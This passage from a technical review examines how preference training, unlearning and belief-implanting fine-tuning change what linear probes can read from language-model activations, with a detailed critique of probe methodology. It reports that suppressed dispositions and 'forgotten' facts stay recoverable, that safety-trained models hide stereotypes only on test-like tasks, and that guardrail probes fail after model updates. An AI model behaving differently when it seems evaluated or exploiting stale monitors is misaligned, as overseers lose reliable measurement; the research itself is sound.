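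The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer, with the layer in brackets. It also shows scores on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality that an AI judge marks out of 10.

| Training | Llama: probe | Llama: MT-Bench | Qwen: probe | Qwen: MT-Bench | SmolLM: probe | SmolLM: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% (11) | 6.33 | 89.0% (24) | 7.35 | 76.6% (19) | 4.84 |
| PPO | 84.7% (11) | 6.23 | 89.0% (22) | 7.37 | 76.6% (18) | 4.94 |
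| SimPO | 84.6% (11) | 6.62 | 89.1% (24) | 7.33 | 76.6% (18) | 4.59 |
| DPO | 80.3% (13) | 6.45 | 84.7% (20) | 7.39 | 76.7% (18) | 4.70 |
| ORPO | 78.6% (25) | 2.12 | 85.4% (22) | 5.41 | 76.9% (18) | 4.70 |
| GRPO | 94.6% (13) | 6.36 | 94.8% (20) | 7.35 | 81.8% (19) | 4.69 |
| KTO | 95.8% (24) | 6.31 | 97.0% (25) | 7.28 | 92.2% (22) | 4.70 |

KTO and GRPO made the raters' judgements easier to read from the activations in all three models. PPO and SimPO left them about as readable as before. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

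ORPO's results probably reflect damage to the models. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times DPO's. The probe got worse only in Llama, whose MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and Qwen, whose score fell from 7.35 to 5.41. It was unaffected in SmolLM, whose score barely changed. A model that has become worse at conversation may also represent the quality of replies less well, regardless of any change in its preferences.

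Damage to the models doesn't explain the DPO results, since Llama's and Qwen's MT-Bench scores rose slightly while probe accuracy fell by about four points. Sinha and colleagues attribute the fall to a rotation of the features that the original and trained models share. To lower accuracy, these features would have to move relative to one another so that some overlap more than before. If the whole activation space rotated together, a refitted probe would be just as accurate. In contrast, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* reports that preference training made chosen and rejected replies slightly easier to separate at most layers, though the choice of dataset mattered much more than the training.

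KTO's gains are the largest in the study and the hardest to interpret. Sinha and colleagues attribute them to KTO's heavier penalty on bad replies, but their settings weighted good and bad replies equally, at 1.0. KTO also used its own version of UltraFeedback, and the probe examples came from the "corresponding" version of the data. If that means each model's own training data, the KTO probes used different examples from the others, which may have been easier. GRPO's gains are more convincing because PPO used the same version of the data and showed none. Fitting all the probes on the same held-out pairs would test whether the difference in examples explains KTO's gains.

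The layer with the highest accuracy sometimes changed substantially, such as from 11 to 24 in Llama after KTO. This is weak evidence that training moved the information to later layers, because accuracy tended to peak twice, once in the early-middle layers and once in the middle-late ones. A modest gain at the later peak could therefore change which layer was best.

### What the crosscoders add

Sinha and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on each pair of original and trained models, using activations averaged over the probe's best layer and its two neighbours. They classified each feature by the angle between its directions in the two models and by the trained model's share of the directions' combined length. They report that most features were shared after every method, though DPO rotated many of the shared features and ORPO shrank many of them. KTO and ORPO kept the most features in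 common with the original model but had opposite effects on the probe. The amount of sharing therefore did not predict how readable the raters' judgements were.

The counts behind these descriptions are doubtful. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the cut-off above which a feature counted as specific to the trained model was exactly 0.5, the value for a feature whose directions in the two models are equally long. A feature whose direction was only slightly longer in the trained model would therefore have counted as specific to it. Between 94 and 97 per cent of the features in each crosscoder had also stopped activating by the end of training.

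Even with better counts, the study would not show whether training changed the models' own preferences, because the probes learned the raters' judgements, which stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues did not apply the original models' probes to the trained models, and they acknowledge that they ran no causal tests. MT-Bench measures the quality of a model's replies, not which replies it favours. The unchanged probes after PPO and SimPO could mean that these methods changed the models' preferences but not how the models encode the raters' judgements, or that the methods changed the models very little.

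### Patching from the tuned model into the base model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, ran the kind of causal test that Sinha and colleagues left out, on a smaller scale. He compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of replies from a dataset by Anthropic, in which people had marked one reply as more helpful or less harmful. For each pair he calculated

D = log(probability of the preferred reply) − log(probability of the rejected reply).

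He then replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the Instruct model's and measured how much D rose. D rose most around layer 8 of 16, and the early and late layers contributed little. Copying only the four strongest components of the activations at layer 9 worked as well as copying all of them. He concludes that alignment is localized and involves few directions.

It is strange for the effect of a full patch to fall again in the later layers. The activation after the last layer contains everything the model uses to choose the next token, so replacing all of it should make the base model's output almost the same as the Instruct model's. The effect should therefore rise with depth and stay high, as it did in "Not Just RLHF". The patch may have replaced only part of the activations, as when Gilg and colleagues patched a single token. Otherwise, patching the middle layers must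 have raised D further than the tuning itself did.

The average increase in D at layer 9 was about 160, which would multiply the odds in favour of the preferred reply by e¹⁶⁰. An effect this large also raises a question about the measure. D sums log-probabilities over tokens, so it is sensitive to length. Suppose a patch disrupts the base model and lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.5. If the preferred reply has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 150, D rises by 25 even though the model has no new preference. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length would remove this effect. Another useful control would be to copy in the base model's own activations for the preferred reply, since activations recorded on a text may make that text more probable whichever model they come from.

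Chaudhury supports the patching result with a LASSO regression that predicts the gain in D from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. LASSO pushes most weights to zero, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero weight. When several layers carry similar information, LASSO often keeps one and drops the rest, so the other layers may still matter. The weight for layer 8 was also negative (−0.18), so a larger difference there went with a smaller gain.

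The paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, but one figure labels the model DPO. Either way, the comparison covers everything Meta did to turn the base model into a chatbot. Du and colleagues and others found that much of the internal change happens in that step, so the middle layers may matter as much for following instructions and holding a conversation as for preferences. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment also covers only one pair of models and a small part of one dataset.

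In an earlier paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) looked instead at where the weights changed. They trained four small models with human-feedback methods and found that the weights that changed most were largely in the deeper layers. This does not contradict an effect in the middle layers, because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its influence on the output.

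### Opposing components before and after DPO

In one test in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. The preferred behaviour was to answer from the passage. Each layer has a part called *attention*, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens. The researchers set the output of one attention layer at a time to zero and measured how this changed the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the difference fell, that attention layer had been supporting the preferred answer, and if it rose, the layer had been working against it.

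Before DPO, in 283 of 300 questions, at least one attention layer supported the preferred answer by more than 0.5 points and at least one opposed it by more than 0.5. DPO raised the share of answers containing the information in the passage from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. It changed each layer's effect by 1.0 points on average and reversed the average effect of 8 of the 32 layers, but 11 layers still opposed the preferred answer on average.

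This complicates the idea that an edit happens in a single layer. If many layers add to or subtract from an answer, training can reverse a choice by strengthening some contributions and weakening others, and a probe might detect only small changes at each layer. Chaudhury's finding that one layer dominates seems hard to reconcile with this, but the two studies used different models, comparisons and interventions. Zeroing a layer can also give misleading results, since backup components may compensate for the loss.

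Zhang and colleagues also controlled the preferred behaviour without changing the model's weights, by training small adjustments (256 to 16,384 parameters) to the activations at a few places chosen from these measurements. On a summarizing task, an AI judge preferred the adjusted GPT-J-6B's summaries to human-written ones 61.7 per cent of the time, against 62.1 per cent after DPO and 44.4 per cent before any preference training. In one configuration on the passage test, however, Llama mentioned the right answer about as often as with other methods but never gave it in the exact form required. Still, a small change to existing activations can produce much of the behaviour that DPO does, so behaviour can change a lot without a large change in how the model represents its options.

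### Preference training that leaves values alone

The studies by Sinha and colleagues, Chaudhury, and Zhang and colleagues all examine preference training, but none checks whether it changed a model's values. *Value Drifts* suggests that those values may not have changed much. The researchers took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on UltraFeedback, the dataset Sinha and colleagues used. They asked it about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue.

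Across the three topics with detailed figures, DPO changed the average probability of a supporting answer by between 0.01 and 0.07. PPO changed it by up to 0.20 and SimPO by up to 0.27, both on climate change. Supervised fine-tuning had moved the same model further, raising the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38.

The cause seems to be the data. The researchers compared the chosen and rejected replies in UltraFeedback and found that most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. A model can learn to write the preferred reply without its values changing. A probe that separates chosen from rejected replies may be detecting style, and its higher accuracy after KTO or GRPO could mean that training made stylistic differences more prominent in the activations.

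The training in *Value Drifts* was also more intensive. It updated all the weights over three passes through the data, with a DPO learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while Sinha and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for one pass at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Learning rates for full-weight and adapter training are not directly comparable, and the starting models differed, but there is little reason to expect that the lighter training changed stances more.

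The same layer-by-layer comparison would reveal more if the two replies in each training pair took different stances. *Value Drifts* includes such a dataset, with 9,453 prompts and two replies to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it, both written by the same model. DPO on these pairs shifted the model's stances, although PPO still had almost no effect. A researcher could train one copy of a model to prefer the supporting replies and another to prefer the opposing ones, then apply the original model's probes to both at every layer. Changes that appeared in both copies would come from the format or style of the training, while changes in opposite directions would be candidates for changed valuations. Patching could then test whether the model's answers depend on them.

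## Old preferences that stay readable after training

Laubrock's fine-tuning changed a model's answers about German texts, but probes on those texts gave almost the same results as before. A preference edit could likewise change a model's choices but leave its original ranking readable from the activations, which would show up as high residual decodability.

Researchers can measure residual decodability by applying a transferred probe to the edited model and comparing its predictions with the old utilities, or by fitting a fresh probe to the old utilities using the edited model's activations. A fresh probe can find the old ranking even if the edit moved it to another direction, but it can also reconstruct that ranking from information unrelated to the model's preferences.

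### Two early findings

Researchers suspected several model generations ago that training can suppress a disposition without removing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Each layer of that model stores 4,096 vectors, each paired with a *key*, and adds each vector in proportion to how well the activation matches its key. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for stored vectors pointing in a similar direction. Several of these made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

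DPO cut GPT2-medium's toxicity score to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors in place. Small changes across the earlier layers together moved activations away from the toxic keys, so the model used those vectors less. When the researchers multiplied seven of the keys by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458 without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The same scaling might also make the original GPT2-medium more toxic, so scaling both versions would be a better test.

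A set of weights survived here, but the activations changed, and a probe measuring how strongly the toxic vectors were active would have shown a drop. The result is evidence that a disposition can be easy to restore, not that it stays readable.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closer to reading preferences in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*. They asked 13 language models which of two words was more positive, using harmless pairs of actions, emotions and numbers. For each model they fitted a linear probe that scored each word, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the two scores into the probability that one word ranked above the other. They then applied the probes to countries, ideologies, religions and jobs. Mistral-7B declined to compare such groups, but its probe scored European countries higher than African ones in 65.6 per cent of pairs and left-wing ideologies higher than right-wing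 ones in 59.6 per cent.

The study includes two comparisons between related models. The probes ranked left-wing ideologies higher in 61.1 per cent of pairs for a version of WizardVicuna-13B with safety training and in 65.3 per cent for one without it. For GPT-J, the figure fell from 71.3 to 44.7 per cent after fine-tuning on posts from a far-right message board. So safety training changed the measured preference little, but training on political text reversed it. Tang and colleagues fitted separate probes for each model, so some of either difference could come from the probes. They also had no record of what the models would have chosen before they learned to decline, so they could not check the probes against an old ranking.

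### Recovering what training was meant to remove

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the Instruct version trained from it. A probe fitted on the Instruct model's layer-18 activations separated tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then gave both models 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored them with this probe. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 and the Instruct model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The base model tended to continue in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model listed arguments from several sides.

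Tam concludes that alignment training disconnected the partisan direction from the model's output without removing it. The best evidence is that steering with sparse autoencoder features for partisan rhetoric changed the base model's text but left the Instruct model's text balanced. However, the earlier study that Tam builds on changed the Instruct model's stances by steering along the full probe direction, so the disconnection was incomplete.

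Adding a fixed vector shifts a linear probe's score by the same amount in any model. The equal shifts Tam found when steering the base and Instruct models therefore don't support Tam's view that the Instruct model's representations still respond. The comparison also doesn't measure residual decodability, because the probe came from the Instruct model, and Tam cautions that its scores on the base model may not measure partisanship. Fitting a probe on the base model and applying it to the Instruct model would show whether the original partisan direction survived.

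Research on *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget particular data, has produced stronger evidence. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a new final step, or decoder, at each layer of unlearned models. Each decoder was trained on 80 per cent of the material the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested on the rest. When asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, three unlearned models gave wrong years, but decoders at layer 28 of each produced the right one, 2005.

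They also prove that this can happen. Suppose that moving an activation by 1 along some direction raises the score of every token in the vocabulary by 2. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the output stays the same. Anything the model stores along that direction is invisible in its answers and readable by a probe. If the effect on the scores departs from uniform by at most ε, then, under the theorem's assumptions about noise,

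information about the forgotten content in the output ≤ ε² × V,

where V is how much that content makes the activation vary along the direction. The minimum amount of information left in the activation does not depend on ε at all.

The proof applies to preferences as well as facts. Mazeika and colleagues froze the final step in their experiment, so training could not stop that step from using the old valuation. But earlier layers could still have moved the valuation to a direction that already had no effect on the step's output.

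A small amount of further training can also reveal old preferences that remain. One unlearning method, SURE, reduced a model's score for word-for-word recall of news articles from 56.3 to 0.0. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten data, the score rose to 39.5. A researcher could similarly retrain an edited model on a few of its old choices and check whether the others return. Giving the same training to a model that never had those preferences would show how fast they can be learned from scratch.

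### Training that leaves less behind

Old information does not always stay readable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.3-70B believe false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Afterward, probes for truth tended to classify the new claim as true and the old belief as false.

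The old beliefs were harder to replace when the implanted claim contradicted basic knowledge, as an inverse cube law of gravity does, and the model's representations of such claims remained distinct from those of real facts. Probes designed to tell implanted facts from true ones usually succeeded even when the claims were more plausible. Prompting the model to accept a claim changed its behaviour in many tasks, but the model often returned to the truth when challenged, and probes distinguished the claim from genuine knowledge. How much of an old belief survives therefore depends on both the method and the belief. Editing a weak preference for one museum over another may leave less of the old preference behind than editing one that shaped much of the model's training.

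Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. With 10,000 training facts, Qwen3-8B acted on new false facts, without attributing them to the prompt, in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, up from 9 per cent before training. To look for remaining disbelief, they used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how each layer's activations affect those of the final layer. They fitted the lens once, on the original model, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as weak as for true facts.

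The original model would have rejected the false fact in its own words, so the researchers had it process the trained model's answers instead. This is a good control because wording then could not explain the difference between the models. However, the trained model gave up its new beliefs under pressure more readily than models trained on a single fact, so a clean lens reading does not mean that a belief is secure.

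Sutradhar and Roger also warn about training against a measurement. They later rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the prompt. Their main behavioural score measured something close to this, so it became harder to trust. The lens was not part of the reward. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model directly against their decoders to remove what the decoders could find. After such training, a low score from the same kind of decoder is weak evidence that the information is gone, so retraining on the forgotten data is a better check. On news articles, the model's word-for-word recall rose only to 26.8 after retraining, compared with 39.5 or more for the other methods. On questions about invented authors, it did no better than one of the older methods.

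### Holding the new preferences fixed

Old and new preferences usually overlap, because an edit changes some choices and leaves others alone. A probe that follows only the new preferences will then also correlate with the old ones. A *partial correlation* removes this overlap. The researcher predicts the probe's scores from the new utilities with a straight line and keeps the errors, does the same for the old utilities, and correlates the two sets of errors. If p stands for the probe's predictions on the edited model, o for the old utilities and n for the new ones, the result is

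r(p, o holding n fixed) = (r(p,o) − r(p,n) × r(o,n)) ÷ √((1 − r(p,n)²) × (1 − r(o,n)²)).

Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the old utilities and 0.6 with the new ones, and the two sets of utilities correlate at 0.4. A probe that followed only the new preferences would correlate with the old utilities at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The partial correlation between the predictions and the old utilities, controlling for the new ones, is (0.5 − 0.24) / √(0.64 × 0.84), or about 0.35.

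Swapping the roles of the old and new utilities shows whether the probe also follows the new preferences. The table compares the worked example with two simpler cases. In all three, the correlation between the old and new utilities is 0.4.

| Probe's predictions | Correlation with old | Correlation with new | Old, holding new fixed | New, holding old fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only the new preferences | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 |
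| Follow only the old preferences | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Worked example | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With 100 independent options, the 95 per cent interval around 0.35 would run from about 0.17 to 0.52. Options on the same topic tend to rise and fall together, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

Noise in the measured new utilities can also make a probe seem to track the old preferences when it doesn't, because controlling for a noisy measurement removes only part of the overlap between old and new preferences. For example, a probe might follow only the new preferences and correlate with them at 0.8, while the true old and new preferences correlate at 0.5. If the measured new utilities correlate with the true ones at 0.9, the probe's partial correlation with the old preferences is about 0.12 instead of 0. Averaging repeated measurements of the new utilities reduces this error.

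### Leftovers that come from the probe

Even a large partial correlation may not come from the edited model. Gilg and colleagues computed partial correlations for probes transferred between prompted personas, holding fixed the utilities of the persona on which they tested the probe. Across 30 combinations, none involving the Assistant, the predictions had an average partial correlation of 0.672 with the utilities of the persona used to fit the probe. The average was 0.293 for the Assistant's utilities, and the correlation with the Assistant's utilities was the lower of the two in every combination.

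The researchers tested whether the Assistant's preferences persist beneath every persona. If they did, the Assistant should have stood out from the other personas. The researchers held both personas' utilities fixed and compared the predictions with each remaining persona in turn. The Assistant came second, behind the mathematician and roughly level with Aura and the strategist.

The 0.672 is a reason for caution when measuring what an edit left behind. Gemma under the mathematician prompt had not previously been a slacker, so it had no slacker preferences to retain, but a slacker probe would still tend to indicate that it did. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so one fitted on the slacker might learn to score short questions higher. The activations still record question length under the mathematician prompt, so such a probe would score short questions higher there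 too.

By this standard, a partial correlation of 0.35 after an edit would be unremarkable. The effect's size will differ between models, so each experiment needs its own baseline. A researcher can prompt the original model with several personas unrelated to the edit, fit a probe on each, and apply those probes to the edited model. If these probes predict their own personas' preferences there as strongly as the original probe predicts the old ones, the remaining signal for the old preferences comes from the probes. Fitting one probe on several personas at once should also help, since such probes transferred better in Gemma.

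### Text that gives the old ranking away

A fresh probe fitted to the old utilities has a different weakness, because it may be detecting harmfulness rather than preference. If the original model disliked harmful requests, a probe can recover much of its ranking from any activations that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An edited model will still make that distinction, whatever it now prefers. In one test by Gilg and colleagues, a probe on their text encoder separated harmful from harmless requests even better than the preference probe did at the end of the user's message.

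The encoder can serve as a control. The researcher trains a probe on it to predict the old utilities from the text alone, then controls for both the probe's predictions and the new utilities. Any remaining correlation has to come from something the encoder missed. This test is strict because the encoder's probe also learns from utilities, so the control may remove part of a real trace of the old preferences.

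In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four unlearning methods reduced an image classifier's accuracy on one class of pictures to 0.02 per cent or less, but linear probes on the same networks still recognised that class 70 to 83 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy would be possible even in a network that had never learned the class, because the features it uses for other pictures may be enough to tell the new ones apart. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore compares probe accuracy on the unlearned network with probe accuracy on a network retrained from scratch without the forgotten data, and counts only the excess as retained information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a probe's accuracy also needs a baseline before it can show that something survived.

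Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control. One of their tests used 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and a decoder trained on most of those questions may have learned facts about an author that helped with the rest. Training a decoder on a model never trained on these authors would show how much the decoder could learn from the questions alone.

Researchers can't easily produce a version of a chat model that never had its original preferences, but they can create an artificial case. They could train one copy of a model to have a new preference, such as liking tasks about sailing, and then remove it with a second round of training. Another copy would go through only the second round. If probes fitted to the sailing preference worked equally well on both copies, the text alone would be enough to explain the probes' success.

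### Views a model knows but does not hold

A model can also represent a ranking without following it, as with the raters' judgements that Sinha and colleagues probed. Tam's probe learned to predict the party of a tweet's author, but a model can recognise a Republican tweet without favouring Republicans. An edited model might likewise represent its old preferences as those of a typical chatbot, without following them.

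As a control, the researcher can ask the edited model what various other people would choose, fit utilities to the answers, and train a probe on each person's ranking. If the probes recover these rankings as well as they recover the model's old one, the old ranking may be only something the model knows, like the rankings of other people. For a fair comparison, the other people's rankings should differ from the model's new utilities about as much as its old ranking does. It also helps to have the model process the same options both when choosing for itself and when predicting another person's choice. A probe that reads the model's own valuation should not switch to the other person's ranking when the model predicts that person's choice.

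Testing behaviour in unfamiliar formats can supplement the probes. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested chat models for stereotypes and found that safety-trained models suppressed them in tasks that looked like bias tests but showed them in others. Grok-4.1, which rarely refused, was biased across all the tasks. But Grok is a different company's model, not an untrained version of the others, so the comparison can't show that safety training caused the pattern. A researcher with both the original and edited models could avoid this problem by testing both on formats the edit did not cover. If the edited model still follows the old ranking there, the ranking is more than knowledge of what others prefer.

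## How a preference probe's reported accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5%

All these tests for leftover preferences depend on probe scores, and a mistake in testing a probe can change its score by more than a preference edit would. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects such mistakes in Kirin's earlier work. The paper's first version reported that a linear probe picked the reply a person had preferred in 84.5 per cent of pairs, and that a larger trained network, the "evaluator", did so in 95.2 per cent. The third version replaces these figures with 61.5 and 64.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

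Kirin studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies to the same conversation. Kirin fitted the probe to the average of the model's activations over each text, while the evaluator learned how to combine the activations of a text's tokens. Both learned to predict the raters' judgements, and the language model itself never changed, but the same mistakes could affect a probe of a model's own preferences.

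### The preferred reply always came first

The evaluator reads two replies in order and gives a score that is positive if it picks the first. Kirin trained it on pairs in random order but always tested it with the preferred reply first, so any bias toward the first reply inflated its accuracy. In a rerun of that test, its accuracy was 94.9 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent when the preferred reply came second. For 75.8 per cent of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

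If s(c, r) is the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) is the score with the rejected reply first, Kirin separates two parts:

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Suppose the two scores are 0.9 and 1.7. The content part is −0.4, so the evaluator slightly favours the rejected reply, but the order part of 1.3 makes both scores positive. The original test used only the 0.9 and counted the pair as correct. Counting a pair as correct only when its content part is positive gives the corrected accuracy of 64.7 per cent.

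The first version checked for order effects. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this check could not detect a constant bias towards the first reply.

### Test rows made from training pairs

Kirin fitted the linear probe to the difference Δ between the activations for the chosen and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two rows, Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels. The first version split the rows randomly into training and test sets, so the test set contained exact negatives of training rows. The probe has no constant term, so its score for −Δ is the negative of its score for Δ. If it classified a training row correctly, it also classified that row's negative correctly in the test set.

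The same mistake instead lowered the accuracy of a second probe, which labelled each reply separately as chosen or rejected. For 74 per cent of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set. The two replies share a conversation, so their activations are similar, but their labels are opposite. The probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label and was right only 21.75 per cent of the time.

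Kirin had taken the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each one. A linear probe cannot show this, because

w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂,

which means that scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. When Kirin kept both rows of every pair on the same side of the split, the two probes ranked 61.5 and 60.8 per cent of pairs correctly. A non-linear network that read both replies together did 0.7 points better than one that scored them separately, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the question remains open.

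Sinha and colleagues also trained their probes on each difference and a copy with its sign reversed. Their accuracies are reliable only if each difference and its copy were on the same side of the train-test split.

### Truncation that removed the replies

The paper's second version corrected both mistakes but made the probe look worse than it was. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, which cuts off the replies in a long conversation. After this truncation, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs consisted of two identical inputs, including 34 pairs whose full texts were already identical. The probe scored these pairs at exactly zero, and Kirin counted every one as an error. This reduced the accuracy of a probe that used all four passes through the layers from 60.6 to 56.5 per cent.

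The third version keeps the last 384 tokens and counts a tie as half correct. Obvious shortcuts do not explain the remaining accuracy, since picking the longer reply is right only 51.8 per cent of the time, and a regression on the replies' lengths and the sizes of their activations reaches only 52.9 per cent.

### How these mistakes can imitate an edit

Kirin also retested the evaluator after each of its five epochs, or passes through the training data:

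| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply always first | Accuracy, both orders | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to recognise the preferred reply barely changed, while its bias towards the first reply grew and then disappeared. The first version had instead described a peak followed by a collapse, and credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right time.

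Refitting a probe after a preference edit also produces two separately trained probes, whose biases may differ. If the original model's probe resembled the evaluator at epoch 2 and the edited model's probe resembled it at epoch 5, accuracy tested in one fixed order would fall by about 32 points. A researcher might conclude that the edit had erased the value encoding, even though both probes read it equally well.

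Testing a probe on the same options it was trained on can produce the opposite error. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise the original model's utilities for those options. The edited model's activations for them will often resemble the original's, so the transferred probe may still output the memorised utilities even if the edit changed how the model values new options. The old preferences would then appear to be still decodable from the edited model.

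The solution is to set aside whole options for testing before fitting any probe. Splitting the data by pair is not enough when each option appears in many pairs, as in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. Different wordings of an option should also stay on the same side of the split. Laubrock kept each human-written text with all the AI-written texts derived from it, and Tsatsos kept "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" because both contain the alarming word "kill".

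If the edit adds a long persona prompt, the extra text may push some options past the truncation limit in the edited model only. The resulting ties would look like a weaker encoding.

### Probes that fit random labels

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, using details that have little to do with what the researcher wants to measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a control task that a model's activations could not have been trained to represent. They gave each English word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

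On ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally good at predicting real parts of speech, but their selectivity differed greatly:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity also matters when comparing two sets of activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to recognise, which helps the probe without reflecting a better representation of grammar. Similarly, a small rise in probe accuracy after a preference edit could mean that the edited model's activations identify the options more clearly.

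The control needs adapting for preferences. If every option had its own random utility and the test used only new options, no probe could beat chance, and the control would be uninformative. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in the test set, such as topics. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* addressed a similar problem with positions in a text by using two controls. One gave every activation at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among the activations at that position. A researcher studying preferences could likewise run one control that gives each topic a random utility and another that shuffles the real utilities within each topic. A probe that does nearly as well after the shuffling is mostly detecting topics.

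*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving each word a fixed random label creates a rather trivial task that, unlike real language, is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so a researcher should run the control on both the original and the edited model.

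### Stale transferred probes

A transferred probe can also fail because training moved the activations for reasons unrelated to value. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties, including whether a prompt was harmful or contained personal information, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. Low-rank fine-tuning did so in 43 per cent. Probes fitted again on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the activations.

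How much accuracy a probe loses is hard to predict from one study to another. Tsatsos found little loss after much heavier training, but in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The loss also depends on the property being probed. In Duan's study, 57 per cent of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8 per cent of those for refusal.

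*Realignment* can repair a stale probe without new labels. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, fits a map from the edited model's activations to the original's, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan's maps repaired the probe in all 111 cases that needed it, while random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched texts made the probes much worse. In Dingeto's experiments, rotating the activations corrected only about half of the drift, and correcting all of it also required stretching or skewing them.

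This repair is safe in Duan's setting because a harmful request is still harmful after an update. After a preference edit, the repair could undo the change being studied, as Procrustes alignment does in the mirrored example, so it would be better to fit the map on text unrelated to the edited preferences. The evidence for a changed encoding is much stronger if the map restores the probe's accuracy on pairs where the choice stayed the same, but the probe predicts the new choice on pairs where it changed.

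A probe's raw scores are less stable than the rankings they produce. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged about 1 per cent of harmless prompts. After one ordinary model update, the same threshold flagged 15.12 per cent, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. The update shifted the scores but barely changed their order. A fall in the average score of all options after a preference edit therefore does not necessarily mean that the model now likes everything less.

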